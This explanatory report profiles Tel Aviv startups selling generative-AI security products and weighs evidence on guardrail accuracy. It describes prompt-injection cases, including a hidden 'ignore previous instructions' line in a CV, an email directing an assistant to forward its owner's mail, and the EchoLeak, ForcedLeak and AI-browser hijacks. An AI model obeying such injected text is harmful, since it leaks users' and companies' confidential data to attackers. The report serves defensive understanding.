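# Tel Aviv's generative AI security startups: Prompt Security, Lasso Security, Aim Security and their peers

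## The companies and the problems they set out to solve

Since 2022 several cybersecurity companies in and around Tel Aviv have sold software that lets businesses use generative AI without leaking confidential data through it or letting outsiders manipulate it. The customers are mostly the security departments of large organisations, including lenders, health companies, a carmaker and US government agencies. Aim Security, Prompt Security and Lasso Security were among the first in the field. Larger security companies bought two of them in 2025, with Cato Networks acquiring Aim and SentinelOne acquiring Prompt. Lasso is still independent.

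These startups focus on the security of large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Employees use LLMs through chat windows, and companies build them into products such as customer-service bots. Developers also use them to build AI agents, which can take actions with software tools, such as sending an email as well as drafting it.

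### Leaked data and hostile text

The earliest worry was data leakage, in which confidential information reaches people or services that should not have it, here through an AI tool. If a manager pastes her team's salary table into ChatGPT to make a chart, an outside company now has the salaries, even without an attack. Elad Schulman, Lasso's chief executive, described salary files leaking this way in CTech's *The Wiz of GenAI security?*, a profile from late 2024, along with CVs, sales contracts and draft emails that employees wanted help phrasing. He also cited Samsung, which barred its staff from outside AI tools after some of them uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT.

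Leaks are harder to control when an employer doesn't know which AI tools its employees use. The industry calls tools used without the employer's knowledge or approval "shadow AI". Prompt's co-founder Itamar Golan told VentureBeat that early customers often discovered employees using dozens of unmanaged AI services besides ChatGPT.

The need for new companies was not obvious. Many businesses already owned data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text for things like credit card numbers. Schulman argued that such software fails with chatbots because an employee can write the card number out in words and the scanner will miss it. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which backed another start-up in the cluster, Apex Security, was less sure. According to its *Partnering with Apex Security*, the existing tools had coped with leaks in many cases, and attention had moved to what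 AI tools produce, such as computer code with compromised components. Sequoia's concession deserves some weight because the firm had invested in a company selling AI security.

The other problem is prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or owner. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system himself. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) mentions a car dealership's chatbot that someone tricked into selling a car for $1. Golan told VentureBeat about a more serious case at a large, heavily regulated company. Within weeks of the launch of its AI support agent, a curious user with no technical training got the agent to reveal other customers' support tickets. Golan did not name the company, and he is the only source for the story.

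In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for someone else, such as an email or web page. Schneier gives the example of an AI assistant that handles its owner's email automatically. A stranger sends a message addressed to the assistant, telling it to forward some of the owner's mail. The assistant has to read the message to handle it, and may then follow the instruction. The owner doesn't have to click on anything or even see the message. Aim's researchers later reported EchoLeak, their name for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that also required no click from the victim.

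In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which gives a good explanation of why software makers can't simply fix prompt injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database can't run that text as a command.

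An LLM has no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach it as one stream of text, which it handles as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). It only predicts the next token from those that came before. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. A human reader would see the recruiter's text as an instruction and the candidate's line as part of a document, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens.

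Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to its real instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has no such distinction, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection. He advises limiting the damage. For example, an LLM that reads email from strangers should not have access to tools that one would not give a stranger. He also warns that no product can remove the risk completely, which limits what any company in this field can honestly promise. At its launch in 2023, Lasso listed prompt injection among the attacks it could prevent, according to SecurityWeek's *LLM Security Startup Lasso Emerges From Stealth Mode*.

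### Aim, Prompt and Lasso

Aim is the oldest of the three. Matan Getz, its chief executive, and Adir Gruss, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2022, according to Lennon's *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security* and SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Aim Security raises $18M to bolster generative AI security* (2024). But in an interview with FinSMEs about Aim's first funding round, which the company announced in January 2024, Getz said Aim had won customers within a year of its founding, which would suggest 2023 instead.

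Getz had been deputy chief information security officer of the Israeli military. He also led a research and development division of 150 engineers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, where by his own account he worked on adopting AI safely. Gruss, a security researcher, had commanded a military cybersecurity course and then worked as field chief technology officer at Laminar, a data security start-up. Aim's first named customers were Cerebral, a health-technology company, and the lender Finance of America. Cerebral's security chief credited Aim with helping to verify that sensitive data was not leaking to public AI tools. Endorsements like this, published alongside a funding announcement, show that the two companies used the product but give little evidence of how well it worked.

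Aim set out to secure what Getz called all uses of generative AI in a business: the public chatbots employees visit, the AI assistants from software suppliers, and the applications a company builds for itself. He thought the assistants were an especially acute problem because businesses connect them to internal data, which can weaken the rules about who may see what.

Prompt Security grew out of a product feature at Orca Security, where Golan and Lior Drihem used GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models, to write instructions for fixing the problems behind security alerts. Golan (2024) recalled in *“Hello, World!” We’re Prompt Security, the Singular Platform for GenAI Security* that the work persuaded them that any application containing such a model would be open to a new kind of attack. They founded the company in August 2023, with Golan as chief executive and Drihem as chief technology officer.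 Golan had written his thesis on transformers, the type of neural network that LLMs are built on, and had worked at the Israeli security company Check Point before joining Orca. Drihem had 18 years' experience at Check Point, according to Prompt Security.

Golan also helped to draw up the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious vulnerabilities in such software from the security organisation OWASP, which ranks prompt injection first. He told VentureBeat that he had wanted Prompt to cover every point at which people, applications and agents interact with an LLM, because he had seen a single-purpose product for prompt injection as a dead end.

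Prompt's first customers are harder to identify than Aim's. In its launch announcement, Prompt Security (2024) claimed "dozens of high-profile companies" but named none. The company was then five months old and had twelve employees, according to Globes' *Despite reserve duty, startup Prompt Security raises $5m* (2024), so some of those companies may well have been only trialing the product. Its early backers included security officers at Elastic, Airbnb and Dolby, who did the same job as Prompt's buyers.

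Lasso was founded in June 2023, but sources differ on how many founders it had. SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026) credits Schulman and chief product officer Ophir Dror. Lasso Security's *Get to know Lasso* also lists chief technology officer Lior Ziv and Yuval Abadi, who runs operations. CTech's profile names the same four, so four is the better-supported number.

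Schulman met Dror at OpTier, a software company, and the two left to start Segasec, which protected businesses against phishing. Ziv was their first hire. The email security company Mimecast bought Segasec in 2019 according to CTech, or in 2020 according to Schulman's speaker biography, Black Hat's *Elad Schulman* (2024). By late 2024 Lasso had close to $1 million in sales, and its clients included US federal agencies, whose business Schulman valued as a seal of approval for other buyers. Its customers now include BMW, the trading platform eToro, the freelance marketplace Fiverr and the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2024 Schulman told CTech that careless employees posed a greater danger than outside attackers.

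### Peers and newcomers

Zenity is older than all three and started with a different problem. Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury founded it in 2021 after working together on cloud security at Microsoft. In September 2023 it still described its business as securing low-code and no-code development, in which office staff build their own applications with little or no programming (Intel Capital, *Zenity Raises $16.5 Million Series A to Enhance Low-Code/No-Code Security*, 2023). It now protects AI agents. Its software finds the agents in a company's systems, works out what each is for and monitors what it does, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding* (2026). Gordon (2026) writes in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* that the company is based in Tel Aviv and works from the premise that "AI risks don't come from powerful models" but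 from agents acting on their own.

Noma addresses similar problems and also examines the models and code that go into an AI application before anyone uses it. Niv Braun and Alon Tron founded it in 2023. In 2025 it had 40 employees in a Tel Aviv development centre and offices in the United States, according to CTech's *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities*. The company now issues its announcements from New York, so the label "Tel Aviv company" applies mainly to its engineering.

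Matan Derman and Tomer Avni founded Apex in 2023, and the company had its offices in Tel Aviv. According to Tenable (2025), the American security company that bought Apex, the startup focused on AI use by developers and ordinary employees.

The companies that announced funding in 2026 are mostly concerned with agents:

- Bloom Security looks for agents and browser extensions on employees' computers. It is a Tel Aviv start-up, according to Adebayo (2026), in *Bloom Security lands $20 million seed*.
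- Neo Security controls ordinary business software that has acquired agent-like features. It has its headquarters in Boston and its development centre in Tel Aviv, as Globes' *Neo Security raises $100m to secure AI agents* (2026) reported.
- Dante Security connects each agent's actions to the employee responsible for it. Two of its three founders came from the security company Imperva, where one of them ran the Israeli operations, according to Orbach (2026), in *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*.
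- Rein Security had thousands of agents under its protection by October, on its own count. Orbach (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*, calls it Israeli without placing it in Tel Aviv.

Above Security, founded by Israelis in 2025, looks for insider threats and treats the behaviour of AI agents and human staff as parts of one problem.

### Why Tel Aviv

Most of these founders knew one another before starting their companies, partly because of military service. Getz and Gruss of Aim both served in Unit 8200, as did Golan and Drihem of Prompt. Noma's founders met there, and so did those of Apex. Kliger of Zenity also served there. But Schulman served in the research division of the Military Intelligence Directorate and found his partners at work, and two of Dante's founders met in an infantry reconnaissance unit. The founders' biographies are better evidence of who met whom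 than of what anyone learned in the military, except in the case of Getz, whose work in Unit 8200 resembled what he later sold.

The founders' civilian careers mattered as much. Prompt's founders had their idea at Orca, Zenity's had theirs at Microsoft, and Lasso's core team had already built and sold a company together. Wiz, the Israeli cloud security company, comes up repeatedly in these histories. Kliger recalled in Globes' *Following in the footsteps of Wiz* that his managers at Microsoft included Assaf Rappaport and Yinon Costica, who went on to found Wiz. Rappaport invested his own money in Aim. Derman and Avni named Wiz as an inspiration for Apex, and Schulman wanted Lasso to become for generative AI what Wiz had become for the cloud. These founders had watched people they knew build a very large company on the last big change in business computing, and they thought LLMs were the next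 one. YL Ventures (2024), Aim's first investor, also compared generative AI with the cloud when it made its case for the company.

The companies also found investors nearby. Hetz Ventures, an Israeli fund, led Prompt's first round. Entrée Capital led Lasso's and brought Naftali Bennett onto the board. Bennett, a former prime minister, founded and sold a security company before entering politics, and Schulman credits him with introducing Lasso to customers.

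The war that broke out in October 2023, when Prompt was two months old and Lasso four, disrupted both companies. The army called up Golan, who served for a month at the front and spoke to investors and potential customers at night. Lasso had eight employees besides its founders, and within weeks call-ups had reduced its working team to five. Golan told Globes that several potential customers were unenthusiastic about dealing with an Israeli company then. Investors remained interested, and Prompt turned down five investment offers.

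## How the products find, inspect and block AI traffic

Most of these products work in the same four steps. They find the AI tools and agents in a company, intercept the text that goes in and out, classify it, and then warn the user, redact the text, block it or only log it. The two earlier examples, the manager's salary table pasted into ChatGPT and the stranger's email to an AI assistant, show how this works.

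### Discovery

A security team can't check prompts sent to AI tools it doesn't know about. Prompt Security uses a small program on each employee's computer and a browser extension to look for these tools. According to SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity*, they detect web chatbots, code editors, and assistants that run in a terminal. The security team gets a running inventory of what staff use. Lasso Security says its version covers more than 8,000 AI tools.

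Agents are harder to find because many never run on an employee's computer. Staff build them on cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce, and Lasso searches those services for them. The security team needs to know which mailboxes an email assistant can read and whether it can send messages without approval, because those permissions determine what an attacker could make it do.

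### Interception

A product can check only the text that passes through it. The companies put their checks in five main places, including gateways for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

| Position | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Text and files that employees submit to AI websites, and the replies | Desktop and terminal tools; browsers without the extension |
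| Program on the device | Desktop applications, coding assistants and MCP servers on that computer | Agents that run in the cloud; employees' own phones and computers |
| Company network | Traffic from every device and server that uses the network | Traffic it can't decrypt; anything that stays on one machine or inside another company's cloud |
| The application itself, or the gateway between it and the LLM | The whole prompt, including the developer's instructions and any documents added to it | Public chatbots; applications whose developers haven't installed it |
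| MCP gateway | An agent's calls to outside tools, and what the tools send back | Actions the agent takes by any other route |

The browser is a good place to catch the manager's salary table, because an extension can read the text before the browser encrypts and sends it. Prompt Security's extension detects leaks to AI websites and can prevent them if the employer chooses, according to its Chrome Web Store listing. If the manager used a desktop application instead, the extension would miss her prompt and the program on her computer would have to catch it.

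Cato, which now owns Aim, sells a secure access service edge (SASE), a cloud service that carries a company's network traffic and applies security rules to it. Help Net Security's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to bring AI protection into SASE Cloud* repeats Cato's claim to "360-degree visibility" into how users, agents and models interact. That claim is too strong for any network product, since a model that runs on a laptop and reads local files may produce no network traffic. Aim's software also covers agents on employees' machines, which should fill some of the gap. Cato planned to offer Aim's functions in its platform in early 2026, according to ITPro's *Cato Networks buys AI security startup Aim Security in debut acquisition*, and sold Aim separately to customers who didn't want to wait.

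If a company built the email assistant itself, its developers can add a check between the assistant and the LLM. LiteLLM is gateway software that passes an application's requests to whichever model the developer chooses. According to LiteLLM's *Lasso Security*, developers name Lasso in a configuration file, and Lasso then checks both inputs and outputs. Rein works closer to the application. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Rein's software as a "sidecar", a small program that runs alongside the agent and can follow a task from the user's prompt to the agent's database queries and requests to other software. A company that bought its assistant from a large supplier usually can't install anything inside it, so it depends on whatever access the supplier offers.

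Prompt's MCP gateway sits between AI applications and MCP servers, the programs that offer them tools. It intercepts each call and response, and gives every server a risk score that changes over time. SentinelOne says the gateway covers more than 13,000 known servers, but that count doesn't show how closely anyone has examined each one. Lasso has released an open-source MCP gateway. Its MCP product also scans servers' tool descriptions, because agents read them and someone could hide instructions there.

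### Classification

Once a product has the text, it must check for confidential data and hostile instructions. A salary table is harder to spot than a credit card number because it consists of names and ordinary numbers that are confidential only in context. To address this, Lasso uses software that assesses the intent behind each interaction.

Hostile instructions are harder still to detect. A filter could look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but David C warns against depending on lists of bad phrases, because attacks can be reworded in endless ways. The usual alternatives are a small model trained to recognise attacks or a second LLM that assesses each request. Either can serve as a guardrail, a filter that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and can allow, change or block them.

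Using an LLM as the guardrail can be expensive, and Lasso says the cost leads most businesses to inspect only part of their AI traffic. In September 2026 it launched two engines, LEAP and RAPID, to address this. LEAP makes the first decision. It runs on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, doesn't use the transformer design behind LLMs, and responds in under five milliseconds in Lasso's own benchmarks. Cases that need more judgment go to RAPID, a model that runs on the customer's own or rented hardware and applies policies written in plain language, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m*.

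Independent tests partly support the cost argument. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems for supervising LLMs and found that the leading commercial LLMs cost ten to a hundred times as much as specialised detectors when used to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's safety rules. But small, cheap detectors existed before LEAP. One of them, PIGuard, cost about two cents per thousand prompts in that test, and specialised guardrails on graphics chips took between 2 and about 100 milliseconds per prompt when they handled many at once. LEAP's speed is therefore believable but not unusual. LEAP is new in reaching that speed on ordinary processors, but a buyer would still want to know how many attacks it misses at that speed.

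Zenity judges the agent's actions as well as the text. It checks whether those actions fit the agent's purpose, its permissions and company policy, SiliconANGLE reported. If the email assistant is meant to sort mail and draft replies, forwarding a batch of messages to an unknown address should stand out even when the stranger's email looked harmless. Rein does something similar by learning each agent's normal behaviour. These methods can still miss an attack, because email assistants normally forward mail and a single forwarded message may not look odd.

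### Enforcement

The employer decides what happens next. The mildest response is a warning that explains the problem to the manager and lets her reconsider. Prompt and Lasso both offer this and call it coaching. Prompt can also redact sensitive data or replace it with placeholders before it is sent. ChatGPT can still draw the chart if Prompt replaces only the names in the salary table, but not if it removes the figures.

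Blocking is safer for the data but gives employees a reason to try the same thing on their phones, where the employer can't see it. Logging lets the security team find out what happened after a leak but doesn't prevent one. Prompt Security records every prompt and response in searchable logs, so the employer has another collection of confidential text to protect.

With an agent there may be nobody to warn. The product can stop the email assistant's request to forward the mail, or hold it until the owner approves. Prompt's MCP gateway can allow, block, filter or redact each call. David C points out that attackers will probably need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

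### AI-SPM and red teaming

Two other products try to find weaknesses before an attacker does. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) lists an organisation's models, agents and their permissions, and flags unsafe settings before anything runs. Aim sells it alongside protection for employees who use public AI tools and an "AI firewall" that guards a company's own applications while they run. Aim's AI-SPM scans internal models for vulnerabilities and bad configurations. Lasso's version also maps the databases and outside tools each agent can reach, with risk scores. AI-SPM might show that the email assistant can read every mailbox in the company when it needs only one, which an administrator can fix without having to recognise any attack.

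Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. SiliconANGLE reports that Lasso automates this, starting with single prompts and working up to attacks that span many turns of conversation, and feeds the results back into its product. Its software can also analyse the developer's instructions to the model and generate guardrails for the weak points it finds. If no attack succeeds, the system may still have weaknesses, because the test covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

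### What 99.8% accuracy would mean

Lasso advertises 99.8% accuracy. Whether that is good enough depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a company's AI systems handle 10 million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and a filter is 99.8% accurate on both attacks and harmless requests. The filter would catch almost all the attacks, but it would also flag 0.2% of the harmless requests, or about 20,000. Only about one in 200 alerts would be for a real attack.

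For half the alerts to be real, the filter could raise a false alarm on only one harmless request in 100,000. Even without that improvement, about a third of the alerts would be real if there were 10,000 attacks instead of 100. Careless leaks are probably much more common than attacks, so the same filter could be more useful for catching salary tables than hostile emails. A false alarm also does less harm if it triggers a warning, which delays an employee by a few seconds, than if it triggers a block, which can stop an agent halfway through a task.

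It isn't clear what Lasso's figure measures. In a March 2026 product summary, Lasso Security calls it an "accuracy rate across content, context, and intent detections" in one place and "threat detection accuracy" elsewhere, and gives 99.83% for one of its engines. The first description could mean the share of all decisions that were right, and the second the share of attacks caught. In the illustrative example, a filter that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time while catching no attacks. Lasso Security doesn't give a false-alarm rate with the figure or describe the test behind it. The summary also predates LEAP's launch by six months, so the number may not apply to LEAP.

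### Independent tests

There appears to be no public independent test of how well Prompt, Aim, Lasso or Zenity detect attacks. Researchers have tested other companies' guardrails, and the results vary widely.

In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, the two best detectors of prompt injection were Lakera Guard, which caught 95.6% of attacks, and PIGuard, which caught 92.1%. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% for PIGuard. At those rates, 10 million harmless requests would produce about 1.4 million false alarms from Lakera Guard and 30,000 from PIGuard, though ordinary business traffic may well be easier to classify than the test prompts. On jailbreaks, every specialised detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. The tests didn't cover agents or real traffic, which most of the newer Tel Aviv companies want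 to sell products for.

A detector that does well on one test may do poorly on another. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors and tested them on different collections of prompts. With false alarms held at 5%, one detector caught 96% of attacks in material similar to its training data, 59% in a collection of harmful requests from elsewhere, and 31% in a larger collection of prompt injections. LLM Guard, an existing product, did about as well as their best detector on the larger collection. But it caught only 0.3% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

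This kind of wording is a common cause of false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guardrail flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one suspicious word and 10.6% of those containing three. Two other guardrails flagged none, but that half of the test contained no attacks, so it can't show whether they would catch a real one. The difference matters for any company whose staff write about security, because an employee asking for help with a report on prompt injection will use the same words as an attacker.

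Using an LLM as the guardrail doesn't remove the difficulty. *SoK* (2025), a study of jailbreak guardrails, tested LLM-based ones on 203 prompt injections and rated their ability to filter them as "modest at best". The LLMs that Waibl and colleagues tested caught at most 69.2% of prompt injections. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had asked them to look for harmful requests, not injected instructions. Newer and larger models in the same study mostly raised fewer false alarms on jailbreak tests but rarely caught more attacks.

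Tests published by security companies call for more caution. In *When Model Guardrails Break*, Suisa and Oxenberg (2026) tried 1,500 attacks on AprielGuard, a free guardrail from the software company ServiceNow, and 42% got past it. Both work for Lasso, which sells an alternative. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reported that the testing company NSS Labs, with support from F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft, published a white paper arguing that many business AI systems fail basic guardrail tests. All three supporters sell security products.

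Buyers may eventually get a more direct comparison. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing different companies' AI firewalls on the same attacks. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks in a model's answers, and hostile documents in the collections a model searches. SecureIQLab says eight of the 32 scenarios test for false alarms. AMTSO, the industry's testing standards body, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date in its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). The plan leaves out separate firewalls for agents and MCP, as well as AI-SPM products that don't block anything, so a good result for a company's AI firewall would give little information about its other products.

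### Limiting what an attack can do

All of these tests use fixed collections of attacks, and detectors generally do worse against attackers who adapt. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer companies that understand how their products reduce the risk. SentinelOne had used the word "stop" when it announced its purchase of Prompt a few months earlier.

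The companies reply that they don't rely on one filter. Zenity, for example, combines discovery and posture management with monitoring and blocking, an approach it calls "defense in depth" in its entry on Gartner's product review site. This is a reasonable answer, but adding filters helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but filters that learned from similar examples will tend to miss the same attacks.

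The models themselves offer some resistance because they are trained to put their real instructions first. According to Akinrele and Gowda, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, its main model of 2025, describes further protections around user input, tool use and final answers. Newer models may resist better, but they still don't firmly separate instructions from data.

To limit the damage, David C recommends ordinary software rules that restrict what the system can do, whatever the LLM outputs. The companies sell some of these restrictions, mainly through AI-SPM and controls on agents' permissions. If the email assistant can send mail only to addresses inside the company, it can't forward anything to the stranger, even if every filter misses his attack. But the owner then has to send all outside replies himself, which is part of the work he wanted the assistant to do.

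## How the companies describe AI risk, and their evidence

The companies describe AI models as rarely dangerous in themselves. They attribute the risk to employees who share information they shouldn't, outsiders who plant hostile text, and agents with more access than their work requires. Customers can pay for controls on all three, which the companies present as making it possible to adopt AI. In a February announcement from Lasso Security (2026), Schulman said Lasso helps organisations block attacks "without hindering innovation".

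### From shadow AI to agents

In 2023 and 2024 the companies mostly warned about shadow AI. Golan told VentureBeat that Prompt at first had to show security chiefs that AI had already spread through their organisations. Once they accepted that, Prompt talked more about how to keep up. By the time SentinelOne bought it in 2025, Prompt was presenting itself as a "safe enabler" of AI. Golan said many customers were surprised that allowing AI under supervision, instead of restricting it, led to faster adoption. That may be true, but Prompt also has a commercial interest in faster adoption because it sells protection for AI use.

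Golan was frank about the commercial advantage of "building a new category", which he said let Prompt "create a budget instead of fighting for it". But when VentureBeat asked how security chiefs get such spending approved, he said the most successful ones present it to senior management as an extension of the data protection they already do. Both descriptions are partly true. Pasting a salary table into ChatGPT is an old kind of leak through a new channel, while an AI agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is a newer problem.

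From 2025 the companies talked more about agents. In 2024 Schulman had considered careless employees more dangerous than outside attackers. By February 2026 Lasso was also offering protection from "rogue-agent behavior", as it put it when announcing that Dean Sysman, co-founder of the security company Axonius, had joined its board. Sysman said businesses were creating "the largest attack surface in software history" (an attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try to get in). He gave no measurement to support this, and it would probably be very hard to make one.

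The change has a sound technical reason. Lasso Security's *Introducing Intent Security* explains that the main risk with a chatbot was its output, whereas agents have memory and tools, so their risk builds up over a series of decisions.

The worry about AI agents still includes the older one about shadow AI. Schulman described OpenClaw, software that gives an AI agent broad permissions for personal use, as "shadow AI with a broader blast radius". In the same announcement, Lasso Security gave mass spamming as an example of "rogue behaviors" and attributed it to someone misconfiguring or manipulating the agent.

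### EchoLeak

The companies' best evidence comes from flaws they have found in other firms' products. The best documented is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot, and in January 2025 they found that a single email could make it disclose a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything.

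The flaw depended on three conditions. Copilot could read the user's private files and messages. It also processed email from strangers together with that private data, so instructions hidden in an email could direct it to confidential material. Finally, information in Copilot's answers could reach an outside server. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would prevent this kind of theft.

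EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click", though the victim does have to use Copilot. In the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the data leaves when the user next asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the hostile email to answer it. The victim doesn't have to open the email or do anything unusual.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and then found further problems (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss thought Microsoft took a very long time, partly because the right teams had to learn about a new kind of problem.

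Microsoft thanked Aim, assigned the flaw the public identifier CVE-2025-32711, and said it had not affected any customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's potential technical impact as "total" and its exploitation as "none", according to the entry reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's acknowledgment is strong evidence that the flaw was real, because the company had a clear incentive to dispute it. The evidence that nobody exploited it is a little weaker. Gruss told Goldman that Copilot could hide where its instructions came from, so victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, and Microsoft was probably the only party able to check properly.

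It is less certain how new EchoLeak was. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* calls the attack the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product, with some qualifications about how it works. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, go further and call it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to take data from a production system. But the only people known to have used the attack were Aim's researchers, and Reddy and Gujral take most of their facts from Aim's report. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considered it a longer version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. He also saw no need for Aim's new term, "LLM scope violation".

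The term was useful to Aim Security in marketing, though. On its page about the flaw, Aim describes scope violations as a new threat that existing public guardrails don't address, and offers its own guardrail against them. Aim also says customers can set Copilot to ignore email from outside the company. That would have removed one of the three ingredients without another purchase, but Copilot could no longer have helped with outside email.

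Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he ran a company introducing agents, and that every Fortune 500 company he knew felt the same. Aim was selling those companies protection at the time. But he also said the lasting solution was to redesign agents so that they separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. He thought AI developers might do this inside the models, which would leave less for companies like Aim to sell. Alternatively, he thought makers of agents might build in mandatory guardrails.

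Other companies have found similar weaknesses. The security company Varonis found a Copilot flaw that let an attacker take details from a user's chat history after one click on a link. Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Research by the browser company Brave concluded that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks of this kind, Fortune (2025) reported. Brave also has an interest in its findings, though a different one from Aim's, because it competes with the browsers it studied.

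### When the affected company disagrees

Noma's best-known finding resembled EchoLeak. In September 2025 it disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and explains that attackers could have used indirect prompt injection to steal customer records. Salesforce confirmed Noma's report. By 8 September it had stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. This fix blocks data from leaving by that route even if the model doesn't recognise a hostile instruction.

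Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot could still retrieve code from repositories on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, after the owners had deleted them or made them private. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had kept copies from when they were public. Lasso Security's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) counts 20,580 such repositories, including one of Lasso's own, from 16,290 organisations. By Lasso's account, Microsoft rated the issue "low severity" and considered the behaviour acceptable, but removed public access to the stored copies within two weeks. Copilot could still read them afterwards.

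The count of repositories probably overstates the harm. Lasso searched for code that had been public at some point in 2024 and no longer was, so its total includes projects that their owners published deliberately and later took down. The 300 or more passwords, keys and similar secrets that Lasso found in the copies are more worrying. Copilot made these secrets easier to find, but their owners had already exposed them, and anyone who saw them while they were public could have kept them.

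Zenity's August 2026 findings produced the sharpest disagreement. At the Black Hat security conference, its researchers showed how hidden instructions could take over AI browsing tools from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity. In the demonstrations, they stole data and, in some cases, took control of the user's computer. Some of the companies issued fixes, while others replied that the tools were working as intended, according to Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the report it received, that the report sent to Anthropic had been marked "informative", and that the weaknesses in both companies' tools remained unpatched.

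The two sides partly agree, since *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) also calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". An AI browser is meant to read web pages and act in its user's logged-in accounts, so a complete fix would remove much of its usefulness. Bargury thinks the design gives up protections that browser makers spent decades building. The companies that declined to change it evidently think the usefulness is worth the risk, at least with the safeguards they already have. A buyer can accept that Zenity's demonstrations are real and still agree with the browser makers that the risk is worth taking.

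Zenity announced a large funding round in the same week, and Zenity (2026) described its activities at the conference as "one argument told three ways". Such timing is normal in the security industry, where research is also advertising. Companies therefore have reason to choose dramatic examples and alarming names, but they can't easily invent a flaw that Microsoft or Salesforce then repairs. For that reason, the confirmed findings deserve more trust than the companies' other publications. They show that attacks are possible in widely used products, but not how often attacks happen or whether the finder's own product would have stopped them.

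There is some evidence of real attacks. Zenity reported that criminals had copied several "skills", which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a task, from a public registry. The criminals let the copies build up a good reputation, then added instructions to steal credentials. Vercel, which runs the registry, and GitHub removed the listings within hours of Zenity's disclosure. Together, the affected skills had more than a million installations, but many of those may have come before the hostile instructions were added. Zenity Labs has also described attempts by attackers to exploit a flaw in a guardrail-testing feature of LiteLLM, the gateway software.

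### Stories about unnamed customers

The companies also describe incidents at organisations they don't name. These are harder to assess because nobody else has confirmed them.

Golan's story about the customer-support agent is the most detailed. He said that the company had done everything the textbooks recommend, including regular red teaming, and that the user also reached internal summaries of other customers' cases. He concluded that AI lets people without technical skills break into systems. Prompt then sped up its work on protecting customer-facing applications and began warning potential buyers about the risks of those applications as well as employees' use of AI.

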